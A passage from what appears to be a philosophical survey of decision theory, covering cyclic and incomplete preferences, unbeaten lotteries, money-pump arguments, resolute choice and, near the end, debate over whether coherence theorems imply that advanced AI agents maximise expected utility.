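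M also ties with B and C, and by bilinearity it ties with every mixture of the three, so no option on the enlarged menu beats it. Similarly, in rock, paper, scissors, an opponent can't gain an advantage over someone who plays each move a third of the time. In the regret example too, if the person rolls a die to choose between a, b and c, there is no option they would prefer to that.

The even mixture is unbeaten only if the three preferences are equally strong. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) gives an example in which 100 delegates vote on a national budget. A majority prefers proposal A to B by 40 votes, B to C by 10, and C to A by 10. If we use these margins as φ, the even mixture scores ⅓(−40 + 10) = −10 against A, so A beats it. The unbeaten mixture gives A and B a weight of 1/6 each and C a weight of 2/3. In a cycle of three, each option's weight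 is proportional to the margin between the other two, so C gets the most weight here.

An unbeaten lottery always exists when the menu contains every lottery over a finite set of options. Suppose two players choose lotteries p and q respectively, and the second pays the first φ(p, q). John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that this game has a value, which is the most that the first player can guarantee on average and the least to which the second can hold them. Because φ is skew-symmetric, the players are in identical positions, so the value is zero. Some lottery therefore scores at least zero against every other, and Lavalle and Fishburn show that we can find it by linear programming.

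The result also holds outside Fishburn's theory. As *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility* (2026) notes, Hugo Sonnenschein showed in 1971 that suitable continuity and convexity conditions are enough for it to hold, even without transitivity. *Continuous SSB representation of preferences* (Pištěk, 2018) proves a version for infinitely many outcomes.

No option is preferred to the mixture before the roll, but the die then gives A, B or C, and the person prefers one of the others to that option. They need a reason to stick to the result, and it can't be the mother's reason for refusing a second toss, since nobody's claim to a fair chance is at stake. This difficulty doesn't arise if the person can divide something instead of gambling. The delegates can spend the money in the mixture's proportions, with 25 per cent going to education, 26.7 to transport, 30 to health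 and 18.3 to the military. But Brandl and Brandt acknowledge that bilinearity then rules out diminishing returns to spending.

### Menus without mixtures

Sometimes lotteries and compromises are unavailable, or the person sees no point in them. The uncovered-choice rule, which voting theorists developed for finite menus, can still be used then, because it requires only preferences between pairs. It permits any option that no other option covers. X covers Y if the person prefers X to Y and also prefers X to everything on the menu that they prefer Y to.

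Covering is transitive even when preference isn't. If X covers Y and Y covers Z, then X beats everything Y beats, including Z and everything Z beats, so X covers Z. Covering therefore can't form a cycle, and every finite menu has at least one uncovered option.

In a cycle of three, the rule permits all three options. For example, A beats B but doesn't cover it, because B beats C and A does not. The rule is more useful on larger menus. If we add A⁻, a slightly worse version of A that also beats B and loses to C, the rule forbids A⁻ because A covers it. A more lenient rule, which permits X if a chain of preferences leads from X to every other option, would allow A⁻, because A⁻ beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Someone following the lenient rule could therefore choose A⁻ when A was available.

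The rule can also guide the self-torturer. Suppose he prefers the higher of two settings if they are at most 100 apart, and the lower one otherwise. Setting 0 then covers every setting above 200. For instance, it beats 500 and everything that 500 beats, which is 400 to 499 and everything above 600. No setting covers any of those from 0 to 200, so under the rule he should choose a setting in that range, well short of the 1,000 that MacIntosh recommends. But this assumes that he chooses once from the whole dial. In any given week he can only stay or go up by one, and going up always beats staying.

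The rule doesn't take into account how strong the preferences are, and it doesn't explain why someone should settle for B when they could have A. It guarantees only that no alternative is better than B in the more demanding sense.

### Doing without a scale

A person with a utility function can score each option once and use that score on every menu. Without a utility function, an extra option can affect the choice among the others even if the person doesn't choose it. For example, the uncovered-choice rule permits only A when the menu is A and B, but it permits B too when C is added.

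Regret can even reverse a person's choice between two acts when a third is added to the menu. Loomes and Sugden's original theory covered pairs of acts, and their *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory* later extended it to larger menus, on which pairwise preferences may form a cycle. One simple way to extend it is to measure regret in each state against the best payoff that any act on the menu would have given. Each of the three acts above then falls short of the best payoff by $2 in one state, $1 in another and nothing in the third, so the acts tie. Now replace c with an act d that pays $5 in state 1 and nothing otherwise. If we cube the shortfalls and add them up, total regret is 65 for a, 35 for b and 54 for d. Since b has the least regret and pays as much on average as a and more than d, the person should choose b. With only a and b on the menu, they would have chosen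 a.

Defenders of cyclic preferences can reply that we should expect this if the alternatives affect what a choice is like. Regret, for example, depends on what else was available. The reply is weaker for someone whose preferences have nothing to do with regret and who can't say why C's presence should make B acceptable.

Choices depend less on the menu when mixtures are available. Brandl and Brandt prove that with continuous and convex preferences, an unbeaten mixture remains a permissible choice when the menu shrinks to a convex set that still contains it. If two menus share a permissible choice, it also remains permissible on the convex menu that combines them. In their example, the delegates' budget stays the same if a fourth proposal, which gets no weight in the mixture, drops out, but if C drops out, the mixture is no longer on the menu and A wins.

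Non-transitive preferences cause more problems for welfare comparisons. If we measure how well off someone is by their own preferences, then replacing B with A makes them better off, and so does replacing A with C and then C with B, which returns them to where they started. The numbers in φ measure the strength of each preference, but we can't add them across the steps to get a total gain. A cost-benefit analysis that summed the values of the three changes would count a benefit even though the person ends up with B again.

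We can still compare two policies by adding up everyone's φ for one over the other. *Welfare Maximization Entices Participation* (2015) notes that some lottery always maximises welfare in this sense, though it may have to mix more than one policy. Brandl and Brandt find that giving up transitivity also provides a way around Arrow's theorem. When the menu includes all mixtures, and people may rank the unmixed options in any way, only one rule treats everyone alike, respects unanimity and compares options without regard to irrelevant alternatives. Under this rule, though, only the number of people on each side of a comparison matters, so a delegate who would be ruined by a proposal counts no more than one who mildly dislikes it.

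Cyclic preferences also make planning harder. In backward induction, someone with a utility function can replace each later choice with the value of its best option. Someone with cyclic preferences can't do this, because how good a later choice is depends on what they compare it with. Lavalle and Fishburn's method therefore lists complete plans in a table, then looks for an unbeaten mixture of plans.

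## Money-pump arguments against each violation

Money-pump arguments also turn on how people plan a series of choices. Recall the professor who prefers contract A to B, B to C and C to A. If the dean charges only for the last of the three swaps, and A⁻ is contract A minus the payment, the offers form this tree:

```
Offer 1 ─┬─ refuse: keep A
         └─ accept: get C ── Offer 2 ─┬─ refuse: keep C
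                                      └─ accept: get B ── Offer 3 ─┬─ refuse: keep B

└─ accept: get A⁻
```

A professor who takes each offer as it comes ends up with A⁻. Planning without foresight doesn't prevent this. The uncovered-choice rule permits the professor to aim for B, but once they hold B, the only alternative left is A⁻, which they prefer to B.

Foresight does help. As before, a professor who expects to accept the third offer stops at C and never pays for A.

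### Paying up front

In 2000, Wlodek Rabinowicz published a money pump that works against people with foresight. The dean repeats any offer the professor refuses, up to a total of three offers, and backward induction leads the professor to accept every time. But the argument assumes that even after making an irrational choice, the professor would choose rationally and expect to keep doing so. Having just made a mistake may give the professor good reason to expect another.

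In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) avoid this problem by putting the payment first. The professor holds A throughout, and accepting any offer ends the series.

```
Offer 1 ─┬─ accept: A⁻
         └─ refuse ── Offer 2 ─┬─ accept: B
                               └─ refuse ── Offer 3 ─┬─ accept: C

└─ refuse: keep A
```

The professor would take C at the third offer because they prefer it to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and they would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between A⁻ and B, so they take A⁻. They have paid for a contract they could have kept for free by refusing all three offers.

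This Upfront Money Pump assumes less about the professor's rationality, because it doesn't depend on how they would behave after a mistake. Suppose they could reach the third offer without making a mistake. They would then expect to take C there, so refusing B at the second offer would have been a mistake, which contradicts the supposition. Now suppose they could reach the second offer without a mistake. They would expect to take B there, so refusing A⁻ at the first offer would have been a mistake, which is again a contradiction. Refusing the first offer is therefore irrational.

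The payment can also be large. If small payments don't change the professor's preferences, the dean can add earlier offers of C, B and A at gradually rising prices. In the *Money-Pump Arguments* version, the victim pays more than $1 million.

The same argument works for longer cycles. Suppose the self-torturer has his dial at setting 1 and someone offers to let him keep it there for a small fee. If he refuses, he will be offered setting 0, then 1,000, then 999 and so on down to 2. At the last offer he would take 2 over 1, so at the one before he would take 3 over 2, and so on back to the first offer, where he pays the fee. Quinn's dial can't be turned down, so nobody could make these offers with that device, but the argument needs only a possible situation in which someone could.

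In 2017, Arif Ahmed proposed a way out called self-regulation, which means avoiding any step that could lead, through permitted choices, to something you would not choose from the full menu. The professor would not choose A⁻ when A was available, so they refuse the first offer and end up with B. Gustafsson replies that refusing is still irrational by the argument above, and he adds a pump that self-regulation cannot stop. In this pump, the professor holds a ticket in a fair draw between A, B and C. After the draw, the dean will offer, for $40, to replace the contract drawn with the one the professor prefers to it. Before the draw, the professor can pay $20 to receive no further offers.

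The professor knows they would accept any of the later swaps, which would leave them with the same chances of the same three contracts but $40 poorer, so they pay the $20 instead. They would not choose either result from the full menu, so self-regulation rules out neither.

### Gaps and the precaution principle

Someone with a gap in their ranking is harder to exploit. Suppose a person holds a ticket for a picnic (A) but is torn between the picnic and bowling (B), and would remain torn if either cost ten or twenty cents more.

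```
Choice 1 ─┬─ keep A
          └─ swap for B ── Choice 2 ─┬─ keep B
                                     └─ swap for A⁻
```

At the second choice they have no preference between bowling and the picnic that now costs ten cents more, so they may take either. If they take the picnic, they have paid ten cents for something they originally had for free. This is the Single-Souring Money Pump. It is a poor scheme for an exploiter because the person may choose bowling, in which case the exploiter has only exchanged bowling for a picnic and made no money.

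To turn a possible loss into a certain one, Gustafsson uses a precaution principle. It forbids giving up X for a later choice between X⁻ and Y unless you prefer Y to X⁻. His argument for it goes like this:

1. Giving up X and then choosing X⁻ is an irrational sequence of choices.
2. If a person's beliefs and preferences are rational, an irrational sequence must contain an irrational choice.
3. Choosing X⁻ at the end isn't irrational, because X is no longer available and you don't prefer Y to X⁻.
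4. So if you end up with X⁻, your mistake was giving up X.
5. Whether a choice is rational doesn't depend on what you in fact do later. So giving up X is irrational even if you end up with Y.

A person who follows this principle keeps the picnic at the first choice and escapes the Single-Souring pump. They then fall for the Precaution Money Pump, in which they again start with A:

```
Choice 1 ─┬─ take A⁻
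          └─ go on ── Choice 2 ─┬─ take A⁻⁻
                                └─ go on ── Choice 3 ─┬─ take B

└─ go on ── Choice 4 ─┬─ keep A

└─ take B⁻
```

Here A⁻⁻ is the picnic at twenty cents extra. The reasoning again starts from the end:

- At choice 4 the person has no preference between A and B⁻, so they might take either.
- At choice 3 going on could therefore lead to B⁻, which is worse than B, and could not lead to anything they prefer to B. By the precaution principle, they take B.
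- Choice 2 is now between A⁻⁻ and B. They have no preference, so they might take either.
- At choice 1 going on could lead to A⁻⁻, which is worse than A⁻, and could not lead to anything they prefer to A⁻. They take A⁻.

They have paid ten cents for a picnic that they could have had by going on three times and keeping their ticket.

### Is precaution a requirement?

The principle adds no constraint for people who satisfy the axioms, so it affects only people whose preferences are in dispute. If someone's ranking is complete and they don't prefer Y to X⁻, they like X⁻ at least as much as Y. Since they prefer X to X⁻, transitivity implies that they prefer X to Y, so they would never give up X in the first place.

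Someone torn between a picnic and bowling may pick either. But if they know that after choosing bowling they could switch to a picnic for an extra ten cents, the principle oddly obliges them to choose the picnic now, even though they could choose bowling and turn down the later offer. This holds even if they are certain they would turn it down, because the argument doesn't depend on their beliefs about what they will do. Gustafsson admits that this may seem puzzling.

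The fifth step is the most doubtful, because we can also use it to argue that the swap is rational. Suppose the person swaps the picnic for bowling and sticks with bowling. They have exchanged one option for another that they don't consider worse, which looks rational. If the rationality of the swap can't depend on what happens later, the swap is also rational when they end up paying for the picnic. Then neither choice in the losing sequence is irrational, and we have to give up the first or the second step instead.

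Rabinowicz has a case against the second. He represents the person by two rankings, one with B above A above A⁻, the other with A above A⁻ above B. Swapping the picnic for bowling is an improvement on the first ranking, and swapping bowling for the more expensive picnic is an improvement on the second. But the two swaps together are worse on both rankings, since both put A above A⁻. Gustafsson points out that the case as stated requires the person to be short-sighted, though it also works if they are confident of sticking with bowling. Gustafsson's main reply is that a rule against the whole sequence is useless if it never requires anyone to choose differently at any point. The rule could forbid buying back the picnic at the second choice, but then past choices would bear on present ones, which his argument rules out.

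The argument also requires gaps to be insensitive to sourings on both sides. If the person remains torn when the picnic gets slightly worse, they must also remain torn when bowling gets slightly worse. Gustafsson argues that a gap involves some perplexity about how the options compare, and that it would be strange if this perplexity survived a small loss on one side but not on the other.

The multi-utility theory implies this premise if losses can be as small as we like. A gap means that one utility function ranks A above B and another ranks B above A, and a small enough souring of either option changes neither ranking. The premise can fail if losses come in fixed units. Suppose that, depending on the utility function, the picnic is worth anywhere from half a cent less than bowling to ten cents more. Adding a cent to the picnic's price leaves a gap, but adding a cent to bowling's price puts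 the picnic ahead on every function. An exploiter can get around this by imposing a small chance of losing a cent. The premise still seems to fail when an option has no worse version, as may be true of never having existed. Gustafsson sets such cases aside because nobody could face them as a choice.

He stipulates the weaker claim, that a gap survives at least one small souring, and counts any gap without this feature as indifference. Surviving a souring is not a defect in itself. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) examines three arguments of this type, including the small-improvement argument, and concludes that they need not reveal any problem for the possibility of rational choice. The case against gaps therefore has to come from the sequence of choices, and it depends mostly on the precaution principle.

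### Paying to avoid a choice

The money pump against violations of independence does not rely on any such principle. It applies to anyone who prefers A to B but prefers a mixture of B and C to the same mixture of A and C. The cautious person who squares the probabilities is an example. They prefer K, a 10/11 chance of $5 million, to a sure $1 million, but they prefer L₁, which is a sure $1 million, to the riskier lottery L₂.

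Suppose this person already has the sure million. Someone is about to draw one of 100 tickets and will offer K in exchange for the million if the ticket is numbered 1 to 11. Before the draw, the person with the million can pay a fee to cancel the offer.

```
Choice 1 ─┬─ pay the fee: $1 million minus the fee
          └─ go on ── draw ─┬─ tickets 12–100: $1 million
                            └─ tickets 1–11: Choice 2 ─┬─ take K

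└─ keep $1 million
```

The person knows they would take K at the second choice, so going on amounts to taking the riskier lottery. That lottery has a risk-weighted value of 0.9901, compared with 1 for a sure million. If utility is proportional to money up to $1 million, they will pay any fee below $9,900 to avoid going on, even though they could have had the whole million by going on and refusing K.

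The forum post *Money pumping* describes an older pump of this type, in which an exploiter sells you a better-looking lottery before a draw and then, after the draw, sells you back what you would have had. The post acknowledges that someone who looks ahead can avoid the trap. It also distinguishes pumps that return you to your exact starting point, which an exploiter can repeat at once, from pumps in which a lottery has already been drawn. Independence violations expose people only to the second kind, so the exploiter collects only one payment per draw.

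### Turning down free information

Cautious people can also lose by avoiding information. Suppose the same person must choose between the sure million and the riskier lottery, but before deciding can find out for free whether the ticket is between 1 and 11. If it is, they will take the gamble. If it isn't, both options pay a million. Looking first therefore gives them the odds of the riskier lottery, so they would rather choose without looking. By the same calculation, they would pay up to $9,900 not to know.

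I. J. Good showed in 1967 that this can't happen under expected utility theory if the information is free and learning it changes nothing else. The value of looking first is the average value of the best choice after each possible answer. The agent can always ignore the answer, so this average is never lower than the value of choosing without it.

A defender of caution can say that the person has reason to avoid the information, because acting on it would mean giving up a guarantee and accepting a one-in-eleven chance of getting nothing. Ulysses had a similar reason to have himself tied up before he heard the sirens. But the sirens would have changed what Ulysses wanted, whereas this person's attitude to risk stays the same throughout, so they are avoiding a decision that their own attitude recommends.

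### Allais and Ellsberg

The Allais choices alone don't show whether a person prefers K or the sure million, so the pump above may not apply to everyone who makes them. Gustafsson has another pump that applies to all of them. L₁ to L₄ are the same lotteries as before, and the person prefers L₁ to L₂ and L₄ to L₃. A coin toss will give the person L₃ on heads and L₂ on tails. After the toss, someone will offer to replace L₃ with L₄, or L₂ with L₁, for $2. Before the toss, the person can pay $1 to rule out any later offer.

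They would accept either swap if they prefer L₁ and L₄ by enough to pay $2. But an even chance of L₄ or L₁ gives the same odds as an even chance of L₃ or L₂. Both give a 5 per cent chance of $5 million, a 50 per cent chance of $1 million and a 45 per cent chance of nothing. So if they continue, they end up with the original odds and $2 less. They pay $1 to avoid this, though they could have kept the original odds without paying anything by refusing every offer.

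The same scheme works with Ellsberg's bets. Tossing a coin to choose between a bet on red or yellow and a bet on black gives a one-half chance of winning, whatever is in the urn. So does tossing a coin to choose between the two bets that people prefer.

Besides the premises of the cycle argument, this argument needs only a weak dominance principle, that losing $2 is worse than losing $1 if the odds are otherwise the same. Buchak accepts a stronger principle, but regret theory, as we saw, violates even the weak one. Someone who follows regret theory might therefore pay the $2, so defenders of the axiom need a different argument against them. The same goes for the draw that defeated self-regulation.

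### When only indifference is intransitive

Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, points out that the classic pump covers only strict cycles, so it is not enough to defend transitivity. The coffee drinker who cares only about taste has no such cycle, so in the Upfront pump she might refuse every offer and lose nothing.

One way to money-pump her is to break the ties with small price differences. If she is indifferent between two cups, she should prefer either one to a slightly more expensive version of the other. She would then prefer three lumps at two cents extra to one lump at the normal price, one lump at the normal price to two lumps at one cent extra, and two lumps at one cent extra to three lumps at two cents extra. These strict preferences form a cycle, so the Upfront pump applies.

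But the tie-breaking rule is a special case of transitivity, so she may reject it. Someone indifferent between trips to Austin and Boston may remain indifferent when Boston costs a dollar more. Gustafsson answers that such indifference behaves like a gap, so a version of the Precaution pump applies to it. The argument then depends on the precaution principle again.

The other way, which Mongin calls the most interesting attempt to extend the argument, uses lotteries. Take three possible states:

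| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | 3 lumps | 1 lump | 2 lumps |
| G₂ | 1 lump | 2 lumps | 3 lumps |
| G₃ | 2 lumps | 3 lumps | 1 lump |

G₁ gives her a cup she prefers to G₂'s in state 1 and an equally good one in the other states. If the dominance principle holds, she should prefer a lottery that is sometimes better and never worse, so she should prefer G₁ to G₂. By the same reasoning, she should prefer G₂ to G₃ and G₃ to G₁. But if the states are equally likely, all three lotteries offer the same chances of the same cups. If she judges lotteries by their odds, she will be indifferent between them and will conclude that the principle, though it looks plausible, fails for people like her.

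### What each argument assumes

All these arguments share five premises, the first two of which concern planning. The first is that the agent uses backward induction at every choice point it could reach without choosing irrationally. The second, decision-tree separability, is that what is rational at a choice point depends only on what the agent can still reach from there. The next section examines this premise. The third is that it is irrational for the agent to knowingly pay an exploiter for what it could keep for free. The fourth is that the situation the argument describes is possible. The fifth is that preferences are irrational if they would force the agent to be irrational in some possible situation.

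The table gives the further premises, following the lists in *Money-Pump Arguments*. "Margin" is the premise that someone who strictly prefers one option to another would still prefer it at some small cost.

| Target | Further premises | Total | Other axioms assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict cycles | margin | 6 | none |
| Preferring A to B but the B-mixture to the A-mixture | margin | 6 | none |
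| Allais and Ellsberg choices | margin; a larger loss at the same odds is worse | 7 | none |
| Gaps | gaps survive some souring; they do so on both sides; ending with X⁻ after giving up X is irrational; an irrational sequence contains an irrational choice; later choices don't affect the status of earlier ones | 10 | none |
| Any failure of transitivity | margin; the tie-breaking rule or dominance by states | 8 | completeness |
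| Any failure of the standard independence axiom | margin; souring one prize of a lottery makes the lottery worse | 9 | completeness, transitivity |

Of the money-pump arguments that don't rely on another axiom, the one against incomplete rankings needs the most premises. We could reduce the number by assuming the precaution principle outright, but that single premise would then contain the doubtful part of the argument.

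The same problem affects the arguments in the last two rows. Someone may like A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, but have a gap between A and C. This violates transitivity without creating a cycle to exploit. Someone may also prefer A to B but have a gap between the two mixtures, which violates independence without reversing any preference. Gustafsson uses completeness to rule out both cases. A person who defends gaps can therefore accept that strict cycles and the Allais choices are irrational and still reject his full arguments for transitivity and independence.

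The margin premise seems mostly harmless, since it would be strange to prefer one job to another and not give up a cent for it. Without the premise, the professor could avoid every pump by never paying for anything. If people care only about things that come in whole units, the exploiter can again ask them to accept a small chance of a loss.

The premise that the situation is possible matters when preferences depend on the alternatives. Suppose someone prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, prefers Rome to mountaineering, and prefers mountaineering to staying at home when Rome was the only alternative. Nobody can face a choice between the last two options, because once mountaineering is on offer, Rome is no longer the only alternative to staying at home. Under Gustafsson's rule for redescribing outcomes, mentioned earlier, the description of staying at home includes whether it is cowardly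 but not which trip was on offer, so the exploiter can offer both options.

### Irrationality or bad luck?

Most people will never meet an exploiter like the dean, so we may wonder whether a vulnerable person is irrational or would just be unlucky to meet one. Derek Parfit objected that cyclic preferences can also have good effects. Gustafsson grants this, since he doesn't claim that obeying the axioms makes people better off. He claims that there is no rational luck, meaning that two people with the same beliefs and preferences can't differ in how rational those preferences are merely because one of them works for a corrupt dean.

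This is plausible, but it leaves open whether the loss is due to a fault in the preferences. The professor chooses well at the first offer, because they can't make their later self refuse C. Brian Hedden compares such losses to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Nobody concludes that either player's preferences are irrational. Gustafsson replies that the two players want different things, whereas the professor wants the same things at every stage and always knows their earlier choices. People who agree completely about what they want shouldn't need protection from one another. This is a strong reply, and it also applies to the cautious millionaire, whose attitude to risk is the same before and after the draw.

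Another objection is that even people with rational preferences can suffer avoidable losses. In one example, you receive an endless series of offers, each adding a dollar to your winnings, and you may stop whenever you like. Each offer looks worth accepting, but if you accept them all, you must give everything back and pay a fee. Gustafsson shows that rationality can't require you to accept every offer, because you would then foresee the loss at the first offer and refuse. But wherever you stop, you could have had another dollar, so he can't treat every forgone gain as a sign of irrationality. He counts only exploitation, where you pay someone for what you could have kept by walking away.

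This restriction is a problem for his argument against gaps. At the third choice of the Precaution pump, the person holds a picnic ticket and can take bowling or go on. Going on and then choosing the more expensive bowling would not be exploitation in this sense, since walking away would have left them with the picnic. To show that this is irrational, Gustafsson needs the broader premise that it is irrational to give up an option and then choose a soured version of it, whatever the person started with. The endless series doesn't refute this premise, which covers only two choices in a row. But someone with a gap can accept that nobody should pay an exploiter for what they already have, and still deny that it is irrational to exchange a picnic for slightly more expensive bowling.

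## Whether past choices may guide present ones

The pumps that work against people with foresight all use backward induction, starting from the last choice. In the Upfront pump, we predict that the professor would take C at the third offer because they prefer it to A, without considering what they planned or what they have already refused. The premise of decision-tree separability justifies this. Without it, we couldn't predict the professor's choice from the last two options alone, so the backward induction couldn't start.

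### The sunk-cost defence

The usual defence of separability is that options we can no longer choose are sunk costs. Someone with a fever shouldn't go to a concert just because they can't get a refund on the ticket. *Money-Pump Arguments* applies the same reasoning to someone who has swapped a picnic for bowling and can now swap bowling for a picnic that costs ten cents more. It holds that the original picnic is no longer available, so only the person's preference between the two remaining options should matter.

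The comparison with the concert is imperfect. People who commit the sunk-cost fallacy waste more money because of what they have already spent, whereas the person who remembers the original picnic would use the memory to avoid a loss. Even if past spending is no reason to spend more, a past refusal might be a reason not to pay.

### Hammond's derivation of independence

In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond showed that separability can support the axioms even if nobody is there to exploit people who violate them. His argument also assumes that if two decision trees make the same lotteries available, the same lotteries are permissible in both, whatever the trees' shapes.

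Two decision trees differ in when the person chooses. In the first, they choose after a draw. With probability p they get to choose between X and Y, and otherwise they get Z. In the second, they choose before the draw, between pX + (1 − p)Z and pY + (1 − p)Z.

1. By separability, a person who reaches the choice in the first tree chooses as they would if someone had simply offered them X or Y.
2. Both trees make the same two lotteries available, so the person must choose the same way in both.
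3. So they choose X over Y exactly when they choose the mixture with X over the mixture with Y, as independence requires.

The same assumptions rule out incomplete rankings. Let A be the picnic, B bowling, and A⁻ the picnic for ten cents more. Someone torn between A and B is permitted to choose either from a menu of all three, but not A⁻. Suppose they first choose whether to keep A or go on to a choice between B and A⁻. The same three options are available, so ending up with A⁻ is still not permitted. But by separability, they may treat the second choice as if A had never been available, and so they may choose A⁻.

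Cycles lead to a similar contradiction. If someone with the cycle A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A may choose A from all three, they may also end up with A in a tree where they first decide whether to take B or go on to a choice between A and C. But once they go on, separability requires them to take C. The same argument applies if the option they may choose from all three is B or C.

People who use backward induction accept separability and reject Hammond's other assumption. For example, the cautious millionaire of the previous section gets the sure million (L₁) if they have to choose before the draw, but the riskier lottery (L₂) if they have to choose after it, because they would then take the gamble K. The millionaire can admit this and say that the shape of the tree matters, as it did to Ulysses. The money pumps add to Hammond's argument by showing that people who let the shape of the tree matter will pay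 to change it.

Someone who rejects separability can instead get L₁ in both trees, by turning down K after the draw.

### Two ways of letting the past count

Edward McClennen defended resolute choice at length in a 1990 book. A resolute millionaire decides before the draw to go on and refuse K, and then does so, keeping the whole million and paying no fee. McClennen defends this on pragmatic grounds, because before the draw the millionaire prefers it to paying to put K out of reach.

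Mark Machina argued in 1989 that the risks a person has already borne can affect what they now prefer, even if those risks came to nothing. His approach therefore doesn't require the millionaire to resist any temptation. He thinks such risks are gone in the way that a meal is gone once eaten. Someone who had curry for lunch may reasonably not want it for dinner, and we wouldn't accuse them of honouring a sunk cost.

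Machina finds the later preference by holding the rest of the tree fixed and asking which choice makes the whole lottery best. For the millionaire, the whole lottery is L₂ if they take K and L₁ if they refuse it. So they prefer to keep the million after the draw, although they would have taken K if someone had offered it on its own.

The millionaire's choice then depends on how likely the offer was. If the offer had probability q, taking K gives the whole lottery a risk-weighted value of 1 − 2q/11 + 101q²/121. This exceeds 1, the value of keeping the million, when q is above about 22 per cent. Suppose two people with the same attitude to risk each hold a million dollars and can now swap it for K. The first had a 10 per cent chance of getting this offer, and the second had a 30 per cent chance. Under Machina's method, the first should refuse and the second should accept.

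Machina can reply that caring about the whole lottery means exactly this. But we need a reason why outcomes that didn't happen still matter to the person. The mother with one treat has such a reason, because the losing child did get a fair chance. It is much less clear what the millionaire got from the 90 per cent chance of never hearing about K. The method also needs a point from which to start counting past chances, as does Epstein and Segal's theory of fairness.

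### Gustafsson's objections to resolute choice

Gustafsson asks what resolute people are doing when they stick to a plan. One possibility is that they are acting against their preferences. In the Upfront pump, the resolute professor would refuse C at the third offer while still preferring it to A. Gustafsson considers this irrational because the outcomes already include everything the professor cares about, so the professor has no further reason to choose A.

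Defenders of resolute choice, such as David Gauthier, have answered that the plan still serves the professor's ends. Following it leads to A, and without it the professor would have ended up with A⁻. *Money-Pump Arguments* replies that this was a good reason to adopt the plan, but that it no longer applies by the third offer. The professor is then choosing between A and C, and A⁻ is no longer an option.

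A defender can fairly object that this reply assumes separability, because it counts only what the professor can still get. But resoluteness has another problem for people with cyclic preferences. It requires carrying out the best plan, and the professor has no best plan, because for each one they would prefer the result of another. The cautious millionaire doesn't have this problem, since L₁ is clearly the best lottery on offer, but they do have to override a strong preference for K.

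Perhaps adopting a plan changes what people want, or makes them unable to depart from it. Gustafsson objects that the professor would then have an option at the start that wasn't in the original tree. If we add this option, we can also attach a cost high enough to make it unattractive, and the professor faces the original money pump again. Besides, a professor who can escape only by giving up the cyclic preferences hasn't shown that there was nothing wrong with them.

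The professor's remaining option is to care about keeping to plans, so that "C, after breaking my plan" is a worse outcome than A. Gustafsson replies that it is irrational to care about this for its own sake, because merely having decided something earlier gives the professor no reason to do it now. He acknowledges that this is a substantive claim about what people may care about, which a purely formal decision theory would not make.

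Many people value being someone who sticks to decisions, and it seems harsh to call them all irrational. But if they are right to value this, a full description of each outcome must include whether the person stuck to their decision, as well as whether they got A, B or C. As with regret and the Allais choices, preferences over these richer outcomes might satisfy the axioms, in which case they are no longer an example of rational preferences that violate the axioms.

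### A rule for people with gaps

All these objections are about people who have to override a preference or acquire a new one, but someone with an incomplete ranking can protect themselves without doing either.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed in 2023 that an agent with gaps could follow a rule of never choosing an option worse than one they turned down earlier. In the Single-Souring pump, the person who swaps the picnic for bowling has turned down the picnic. The rule then forbids the picnic at ten cents extra, which is worse, so they stay with bowling. This doesn't go against any of their preferences, because they didn't prefer the more expensive picnic to bowling. They may also keep the picnic at the first choice, and in either case they never pay the extra ten cents.

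The rule also helps in the Precaution pump. If the person goes on three times, they have turned down bowling, so the rule forbids them from taking the more expensive bowling at the last choice, and they keep their picnic. Since they can foresee this, they have no reason to pay at the start.

The rule won't force someone to act against a preference if their strict preferences are transitive, they know the decision tree and they look ahead. Suppose such a person had turned down X, and the rule now forced them to choose Z even though they prefer Y. The rule would forbid Y because it is worse than X. Since they prefer X to Y and Y to Z, they would also prefer X to Z. Both remaining options would then be worse than X, so they would not have turned X down.

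Also in 2023, Sami Petersen developed a formal choice rule for agents with incomplete preferences and proved that it keeps them from pursuing dominated strategies, which lead to a worse result than another available plan. In a tree without chance, an agent can avoid such strategies by starting with a plan whose result is maximal, meaning that it prefers no other plan's result. Each choice can only remove options, so nothing better becomes available later. In a tree with chance, independence similarly ensures that the best overall plan contains no step that is worse than its alternative. The millionaire violates independence, and their best plan contains such a step.

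Gustafsson discusses the same idea as a form of resolute choice in which people follow a plan unless they prefer not to. He agrees that it doesn't require anyone to choose against their preferences, but he doesn't see why departing from the plan would be irrational. At the end of the Single-Souring pump, the person doesn't prefer bowling to the more expensive picnic, so he sees no reason why they shouldn't take the picnic.

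If the rule is only a good habit, this objection succeeds. Gustafsson's argument for the precaution principle depends on whether taking the more expensive picnic *would* be irrational, and it would not be for someone who is free to drop the rule at any time. The rule blocks the argument only if it is a requirement of rationality, so its supporters must reject separability. They have a better case than the professor or the millionaire, because the rule protects people from a loss and never requires them to give up anything they prefer. But these are reasons to adopt the rule at the start, and Gustafsson can still ask why they require anyone to follow it at the end.

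### Do theorems show that gaps lead to losses?

Thornley was more interested in what advanced artificial agents will do than in what rationality requires. Writers on AI safety had often claimed that "coherence theorems" show an agent will pursue dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility. They concluded that sufficiently advanced agents would maximise expected utility.

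Thornley replied that there are no such theorems. Neither von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem nor Savage's is about losses. Dutch book arguments show that people with certain degrees of belief will accept bets that together guarantee a loss, but these arguments constrain beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem does connect avoiding dominated strategies with maximising expected utility, though it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

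Money-pump arguments have the right kind of conclusion, but they aren't theorems, because they rest on premises like separability that people can reject. Thornley's rule is more powerful when applied to artificial agents than in the debate about rationality. An artificial agent that remembers what it turned down and follows the rule won't lose anything in these pumps, whether or not it would be irrational to stop following it.

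### Would the agent do better without its gaps?

John Wentworth and David Lorell answered in 2023 that agents with incomplete preferences can gain by committing to choices that complete them. They picture the agent as a committee whose members must all approve a trade, a requirement that works much like Bewley's inertia rule. In their example, the committee prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but can't rank anchovy against either.

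In a simple version, the committee is equally likely to start with mushroom or with anchovy. If it has mushroom, someone will offer to swap it for anchovy. If it has anchovy, someone will offer to swap it for pepperoni. There are no other offers.

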